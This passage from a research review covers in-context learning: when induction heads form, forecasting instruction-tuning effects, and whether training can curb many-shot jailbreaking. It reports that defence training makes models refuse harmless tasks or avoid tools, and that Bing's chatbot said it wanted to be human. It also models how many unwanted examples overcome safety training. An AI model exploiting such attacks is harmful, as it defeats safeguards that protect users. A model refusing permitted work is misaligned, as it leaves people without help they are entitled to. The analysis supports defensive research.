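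### When induction heads form

The closest thing to a forecast for real pretraining is a formula for when induction heads start to form. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters on web text and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. They measured how strongly each model's best head attended to the token it should copy, and took the start of the rapid rise as the time of emergence. The number of weight updates before this point was approximately

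U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference.

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed to form the heads by about 23%. Since each update then uses twice as many tokens, the heads form after about 55% more text. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by 35% and increases the amount of text by about 30%.

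Pythia used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, so the formula predicts that the rise starts after about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is consistent with the jump in copying that Niu and colleagues saw in Pythia-12B between steps 512 and 1,000, because Aoyama and colleagues found that copying accuracy improves slightly later than attention. But this is not an independent test, since six smaller Pythia models were among the 35 models used to fit the formula.

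The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because runs with larger batches and contexts use many more tokens per update, which accounts for much of the variation. When the researchers fitted the formula to 80% of the models and used it to predict the number of updates for the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation. This is still a good result for a formula based on two numbers that a developer knows before training begins. However, the test used runs that had already finished, not predictions made before a new run.

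The exponents also depend on the measure of emergence. When Aoyama and colleagues dated emergence by copying accuracy, the exponent for batch size changed from 0.37 to 0.59 and the exponent for context length from 0.62 to 0.80. Testing the formula on more large models will be difficult because few developers release early enough checkpoints. OLMo's earliest released checkpoint came after about 4 billion tokens of training, when the heads had probably already formed.

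A model whose induction heads form earlier is not necessarily better. As the batch size grew to 64, the heads formed after fewer updates and the final loss improved, but the loss got worse with larger batches. Repetition in the training text, which strengthens the heads, had no significant effect on when they formed, so a developer would need to forecast their timing and strength separately.

The formula is a weak predictor of few-shot learning because it does not cover the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt found to matter more in larger models. It also does not predict whether in-context learning will later fade.

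### Why the theories do not yet reach language models

To apply the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues to a language model, researchers would need to know the number of tasks in its training text, and the loss and complexity of both a memorising and a generalising predictor. None of these quantities has an agreed definition for natural text. A language model can also continue a prompt in far more ways than these two.

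Language models have so far shown no lasting decline in ICL, which is consistent with the theory. If context keeps supplying information that the weights cannot store, memorising has no overall loss advantage and ICL need not fade. But the theory would also be consistent with a later decline, because nobody has measured ΔL for a language model. Without that measurement, it cannot predict whether ICL will decline.

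Demir and Doğan (2025), in *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, analyse a setting closer to real data, in which transformers with MLPs learn from several sources at once. They found that the most useful sources have structured relationships between their variables and little noise. They also experimented with sentiment classification in several languages, treating each language as a source. Their theory concerns simplified models and does not cover instruction tuning.

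### Forecasting the effect of an instruction-tuning mixture

Researchers can predict some effects of instruction-tuning mixtures on accuracy. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) used trial runs to map how data sources affect performance on different targets. It then predicted the effect of switching from equal shares of every source to a selected mixture, with 6,000 training examples in each. The researchers recorded their predictions before starting the 54 test runs.

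In the eight cases where the mixtures differed, the predictions had a smaller average error than two simple alternatives. One assumed no change and was wrong by 6.2 percentage points on average. The other used only the number of sources and predicted a drop in accuracy in nearly every case. Eight cases are few, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes depended mostly on two large effects. More importantly, the predictions were for accuracy on reasoning tasks, which can rise while a model becomes worse at learning from its prompt.

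*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) chooses tuning data based on the effect examples have in a prompt. This could help developers select useful examples, but it does not predict how well the tuned model will learn in context.

A forecast of in-context learning would need separate predictions for accuracy with unrelated labels, accuracy with flipped labels and the loss on varied answers. Instruction tuning can move these in different directions, so a formula for a single score would probably fail. Researchers would also need much larger tests than the usual 100 questions, because many of the effects are only a few percentage points. With 2,500 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1 percentage point.

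The most useful property of the training data to measure may be how much each example depends on its context. Researchers could run the base model on every response with and without the supporting text or demonstrations and record the difference in loss, which would be a rough counterpart to ΔL. Goyal and colleagues' filtering experiments suggest that this dependence matters. Researchers could also measure the share of examples with demonstrations, the share with arbitrary labels, and the number of different answers shown for each instruction.

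Researchers would need to measure the starting model separately because a base model, unlike the untrained networks in the synthetic experiments, already has strong priors about familiar labels. They could estimate the strength of these priors by counting the contradictory demonstrations needed to override them. They would also have to include the learning rate and the length of tuning, and test several checkpoints, because reliance on context can rise and then fall within one run.

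With these measurements, researchers could tune copies of one base model on many mixtures, fit a formula to the results, and record its predictions for mixtures they had not yet tried. To be useful, the formula would have to predict better than the assumption that every mixture has the same average effect. It would then need to work on a different base model without being refitted. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning would need separate tests.

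## Can training limit in-context learning of unwanted behaviour and keep the useful kind?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests and avoid some behaviours, but a suppressed behaviour can return when the prompt contains enough examples of it. Anil and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning increased the number of examples needed but did not prevent this (summarised in Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, 2024).

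Anwar and colleagues wanted tools for adjusting in-context learning (ICL). To solve this problem, those tools would have to reduce the effect of examples of unwanted behaviour without making examples of a translation, a classification rule or a correction less effective. Whether training can do this depends on which part of the ICL curve it changes.

### A behaviour's prior and the weight of each example

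Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for the curve by treating the model as unsure which task a prompt belongs to. Each task m has a prior ρₘ, which is the probability the model gives it before seeing any examples. It also has a likelihood Pₘ, the probability of an example like those in the prompt if m is the task. The derivation has three steps:

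1. If the examples are independent once the task is known, n of them have a probability of Pₘⁿ under task m.
2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of task m after n examples is Pₘⁿρₘ divided by the sum of Pₘⁿρₘ over all tasks.
3. To predict the next example, the model averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by these probabilities.

The probability of another example of the same kind is therefore

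p(n) = Σₘ Pₘⁿ⁺¹ρₘ / Σₘ Pₘⁿρₘ.

Some examples are more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues replace n with Kn, where K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples.

For a single behaviour, the formula needs only two tasks. Let ρ₁ and P₁ describe the behaviour and ρ₀ and P₀ the alternative. After n examples, the log-odds that the prompt calls for the behaviour are

log(ρ₁/ρ₀) + Kn · log(P₁/P₀).

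This is a straight line. The prior sets its starting point, and K and the ratio P₁/P₀ set its slope. The line reaches zero, where the odds are even, at

n* = log(ρ₀/ρ₁) / (K · log(P₁/P₀)).

If P₁ is larger than P₀, enough examples will bring the model to even odds, however low the prior is. Training that changes only the prior can therefore delay the behaviour but not prevent it.

### A worked case

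Suppose that K is 1, the behaviour has a prior of 10%, and each example favours it by a ratio of four to one. The odds are then even after about 1.6 examples. The table shows the effect of training that lowers the prior, the ratio or both. The last four columns give the probability that the prompt calls for the behaviour.

| Prior | Ratio P₁/P₀ | Even odds after | 2 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
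|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.6 examples | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 5.0 examples | 1.6% | 51% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 5.4 examples | 20% | 46% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 17 examples | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5% | 77% |

Cutting the prior from 10% to 0.1% raises the number of examples needed to reach even odds only from about 1.6 to about 5. Lowering the ratio to 1.5 while keeping the prior at 10% raises it slightly more, to about 5.4.

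These two changes have similar effects with five examples, but not with fewer or more. With two examples, the lower prior protects much better (1.6% against 20%). With ten, it gives almost no protection, while the lower ratio still gives a little. A developer who tests only short prompts would therefore overrate training that changes the prior. Training that changed only the prior would have to reduce it to about one in 10⁶⁰ to move the even-odds point to 100 examples. With the prior at 10%, lowering the ratio to about 1.02 would do the same.

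The formula also limits how often the behaviour can appear. Even when the model assigns 100% probability to the prompt calling for the behaviour, it shows the behaviour only with probability P₁. If P₁ is 0.8 and P₀ is 0.2, their ratio is 4 and the curve levels off at 80%. Training that reduced P₁ to 0.3 without changing P₀ would lower the ratio to 1.5 and cap the behaviour at 30%, however many examples the prompt contained.

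### When later examples count for less

In full language models, each further example seems to add less evidence than the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, therefore write the log-odds after N examples as

b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the weight of the first example and α controls how quickly later ones lose weight. Wurgaft and colleagues used the same discount for training steps in their theory of fading. The odds are even at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

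With a 10% prior, α = 0.5 and a first example that still favours the behaviour four to one, the behaviour reaches even odds after about 2.5 examples. Cutting the prior to 0.1% raises that to about 25 examples, and lowering the first example's ratio to 1.5 with the prior still at 10% raises it to about 29. Lowering the prior therefore delays the behaviour for longer than in Arora and colleagues' formula, but enough examples still produce it.

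Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using yes-or-no questions that the model could answer in line with one of five personalities or outlooks. They shifted b by adding a vector to the model's internal activations (activation steering), not by training. Steering moved the curves sideways, as a change in the prior should. The formula predicted the crossover points for steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.97. It also worked for a flipped-label test on financial sentences, so it isn't specific to unwanted behaviour.

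### What post-training changed

Arora and colleagues pretrained small transformers (3 to 16 layers, at most 114 million parameters) on sequences from five equally common artificial sources to find out which parts of the curve post-training affects. They then fine-tuned the models to favour one source and measured how well in-context examples could bring back the other four.

A small amount of supervised fine-tuning shifted the prior strongly towards the favoured source but left the models' knowledge of the others mostly intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. With enough data, fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the models gave to examples from the other sources. So supervised fine-tuning can reduce the learnability of the other sources as well as their prior, at least in small models where it can use as much data as pretraining.

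Preference optimisation affected the models' knowledge more. Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), with a sequence from the favoured source as the better response in each pair and one from another source as the worse. In these models, DPO reduced the probabilities of examples from every source, including the favoured one, so its effect on learnability was not selective. It also distorted the ICL curves enough that all four formulas they compared fitted worse.

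Arora and colleagues compared two full language models, Llama 3.1 8B Base and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two reasoning tests, three personality tests and a set of harmful requests. The fitted priors for the unwanted personalities and harmful answers were lower in the Instruct model. With enough examples, however, both models put the probability that the prompt called for the behaviour close to 1, so alignment had not made the behaviour less learnable in context. They suggest that instruction tuning may use too little compute, relative to pretraining, to change more than the prior.

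The Instruct model's probabilities were generally higher than the Base model's, except on the harmful requests. Post-training therefore did not affect all in-context learning equally. But this is only one pair of models, and some of the Instruct model's advantage may come from better zero-shot performance.

The split between prior and learnability also depends on which formula is used. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the average errors of the four formulas ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula did best in one demanding test on the synthetic data, where the formulas had to predict the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian account of language models but do not prove it.

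### Training that flattened the curve

Developers can also train models on prompts that contain unwanted examples followed by an appropriate reply. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that targeted fine-tuning neutralised the effect for prompts with up to 256 examples. Outside researchers later still found the effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, perhaps because their examples differed from Meta's. Developers do not seem to have published similar measurements for their newest models.

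Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 prompts. Some prompts contained examples of insults or answers to harmful questions, followed by a reply that did not continue the pattern. They computed the loss only on that reply. The other prompts were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence tasks, included to preserve in-context learning.

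The researchers plotted the loss on unwanted replies against the number of examples in the prompt, using logarithmic scales for both. A downward slope means that more examples make the unwanted reply more likely. After fine-tuning, the slope was about zero or slightly upward on three of the four test sets, and still downward but less steep on the fourth. With the longest prompts, the share of replies that an AI judge considered appropriate rose after fine-tuning from 4% to 100% on the insults test set, and from 56–79% to 96–99% on the three sets of harmful questions.

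On the one task used to test ordinary ICL, the model performed almost exactly as it had before fine-tuning, with anywhere from 1 to 64 examples. It saw strings of ones and zeros paired with strings of the words "even" and "odd", and had to work out the rule without instructions. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests. But in long, harmless conversations, AI judges preferred the original model's replies by about 53% to 22%.

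The result conflicts with Anil and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning left the slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery think their method worked because the training prompts presented the unwanted examples in varied formats. They found that the protection did not extend beyond the training set without that variety.

It is also unclear whether the protection would hold with more examples. The tests used at most 48, and Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolate that the behaviour might return on one test set at around 256. The evidence that training preserved ordinary ICL is limited too, because it comes from one task and the training data included practice at learning from examples. Even so, this is the clearest case of training that reduced the effect of unwanted examples without weakening a useful kind of ICL.

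Other training methods have had larger side effects. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, MTSA (reinforcement learning) and MUSE (preference optimisation), on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Measure | Original model | MTSA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after unwanted examples | 63.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
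| Average score on seven tests of usefulness | 33.9 | 31.3 | 32.1 |
| Harmless requests refused on one test | 9% | not tested | 28% |

Both methods cut harmful answers by more than half, but they also lowered all seven usefulness scores, including those on two tests with long documents. Chen and colleagues compared the methods at only one number of examples, so their results can't show whether training flattened the rise in harmful answers as examples are added or only delayed it.

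### Harmless examples and refusal

Training can also change which examples make an unwanted behaviour more likely. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, gave four models a mixture of examples in which an assistant helped with harmless requests and examples in which it helped with harmful ones. All four models distinguished between the two kinds. If a model had learned only that the assistant always helps, both kinds should have made it more likely to answer a new harmful request.

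Dai and Patel then compared OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of its post-training. They modelled the log-odds of a harmful answer as

β₀ + β₁ · log(N_h + 1) + β₂ · log(N_b + 1),

where N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of the harmless examples when the number of harmful ones stays the same.

| Stage of OLMo 3.1 32B | β₂ | Change in odds from 32 harmless examples |
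|---|---|---|
| After supervised tuning | +0.092 | 38% higher |
| After preference optimisation | −0.011 | 4% lower, not significant |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.012 | 4% lower, not significant |

After supervised tuning, examples of ordinary helpfulness in the prompt made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Preference optimisation removed this effect. Reinforcement learning then lowered the overall rate of harmful answers but left β₂ almost unchanged. The finished model still gave more harmful answers as the share of harmful examples grew, though ordinary helpful examples no longer had this effect.

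Thirty-two harmless examples roughly halved the odds of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, hardly reacted to harmful or harmless examples, even with 128 in the prompt. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it to resist such prompts. They did not test its ICL on ordinary tasks, so it is unclear whether that is weak too.

They also tested whether a model that refuses a request still learns other things from the same prompt, and the result differed between models. Every example reply in the prompt began with the same neutral label. When Llama 3.1 8B refused, it still copied the label 87% of the time, so it had learned the format without taking on the behaviour. Gemma 4 31B often copied the label when it answered but almost never when it refused.

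### Millière's argument

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that this weakness comes from the same ability that makes language models useful, so developers will find it very hard to remove without severely reducing what the models can do. The main argument has four steps:

1. Language models are versatile because they can take on new tasks from a prompt.
2. Experiments suggest that ICL resembles gradient descent, the process that adjusts a network's weights in training. Each example in a prompt works like a step of temporary fine-tuning.
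3. Real fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data can undo safety training, so the temporary kind should be able to do so too. Longer prompts allow more steps.
4. Safety training leaves unwanted abilities in place. Here Millière relies on Kotha and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning can bypass an ability without erasing it.

On this view, better safety training only lengthens the prompt needed to undo it. Millière adds that developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and that these aims conflict, so giving more weight to one makes a model worse at the other.

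Millière concedes that most of the evidence for the second step comes from small models studied under simplifying assumptions, and that the link between usefulness and vulnerability might not hold at every scale. The original argument also concerned the methods available in 2023, before the experiments in which researchers trained models directly on prompts with unwanted examples.

### Does weaker learning of one kind mean weaker learning of every kind?

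Some evidence supports a shared mechanism. According to Anthropic, harmless tasks follow the same kind of power law as unwanted behaviour as the number of examples grows. But two power laws can have different slopes. In Arora and colleagues' formula, training that lowered K would weaken all ICL, whereas training that lowered P₁/P₀ for one behaviour would not affect other tasks.

The comparison with fine-tuning also leaves the question open, because even if every example acts like a training step, the size and direction of that step depend on the model's starting weights, which safety training can change. Chen and colleagues also treat ICL as temporary fine-tuning, and they found that the internal representation of a harmful request moved steadily away from the region associated with refusal as the number of unwanted examples grew. But the examples evidently did not all have the same effect,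 since adding a single refusal to a prompt with 32 unwanted examples reduced harmful answers from 63.5% to 4.2%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training gives refusal examples an unusually strong effect. They did not test this on a model without safety training, and their mathematical account relies on a first-order approximation that may not hold for long prompts.

Earlier results also suggest that ICL relies on more than one mechanism, so training could affect one kind of ICL more than another. Flan-PaLM learned unrelated labels better than PaLM but followed flipped labels less. Yin and Steinhardt found that copying and few-shot learning depend on largely different attention heads in larger models. Neither result involved safety training.

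Separating wanted from unwanted behaviour is harder than separating two kinds of task. A useful correction and an unwanted example can both require the model to override a trained response, so they may depend on the same mechanism. The model therefore has to tell them apart by their content. Millière's argument is strongest on this point, because training that made all trained responses harder to override would block useful corrections too.

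Safety training often relies on crude distinctions. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes how agents, models that act by using software tools, can learn shortcuts from defence training. If certain words or formats appear mainly in training examples of attacks, the model may react to those cues instead of to the threat. It may then refuse harmless tasks or avoid using tools altogether. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in reasoning models. Training-based defences mostly reduced successful attacks but increased refusals of harmless requests, or did the reverse, and did not consistently improve both.

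Neither study directly tests learning from examples, but both show how training against one danger can make a model less useful. By contrast, Ackerman and Panickssery's model resisted unwanted examples better while refusing fewer harmless requests. That is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off, though a result from one 8-billion-parameter model can't rule out larger models becoming less useful, or the same happening with longer prompts.

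### Safety also depends on in-context learning

Weakening all ICL could make a model less safe, because developers and users also rely on prompts to control it. Many products place instructions for the model before every conversation. According to Millière, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it wanted to be human and was in love with him, the company added rules to its hidden instructions, which made its behaviour much more acceptable without further training. A model less responsive to its prompt would have been harder to correct this way.

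Prompts also supply facts that have changed since training, such as a product recall or a new medical guideline. Suppose a correction starts with the same prior and the same weight per example as the unwanted behaviour in the worked case. If training halved K, the number of examples needed for even odds would rise from 1.6 to 3.2 for both the behaviour and the correction. If the model had learned the outdated answer so thoroughly that the correct one had a prior of only 0.1%, halving K would raise the number needed for the correction from 5 to 10.

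Dierking and colleagues found that post-training can make models less able to follow an instruction that goes against a trained preference. Even a modest loss of this ability can matter, because users often give only one instruction. The loss is helpful when the preference protects people, but harmful when the preference is the mistake that needs correcting.

Reducing the effect of every example would weaken the protective ones along with the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues' added refusal worked only because the model responded to it, and the harmless examples that halved the odds of a harmful answer in Llama and Gemma also worked through the prompt.

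Developers can also classify and modify a prompt before the model reads it. Anthropic had more success with such methods than with training, and one of them reduced the success rate of attacks from 61% to 2%. These methods leave the model's in-context learning unchanged, but they can miss unfamiliar attacks or interfere with legitimate prompts, and Anthropic was still studying how they affect usefulness.

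To test whether training limits only the in-context learning of unwanted behaviour, researchers could measure ICL curves for unwanted behaviours and for useful corrections, before and after training. Some of the behaviours should be absent from the training data, and some prompts should be longer than any the model trained on. Before it sees any in-context examples, the model should also be about as likely to make the corrections as to show the unwanted behaviours, because a correction it is already likely to make would need few examples even if training had weakened its in-context learning.
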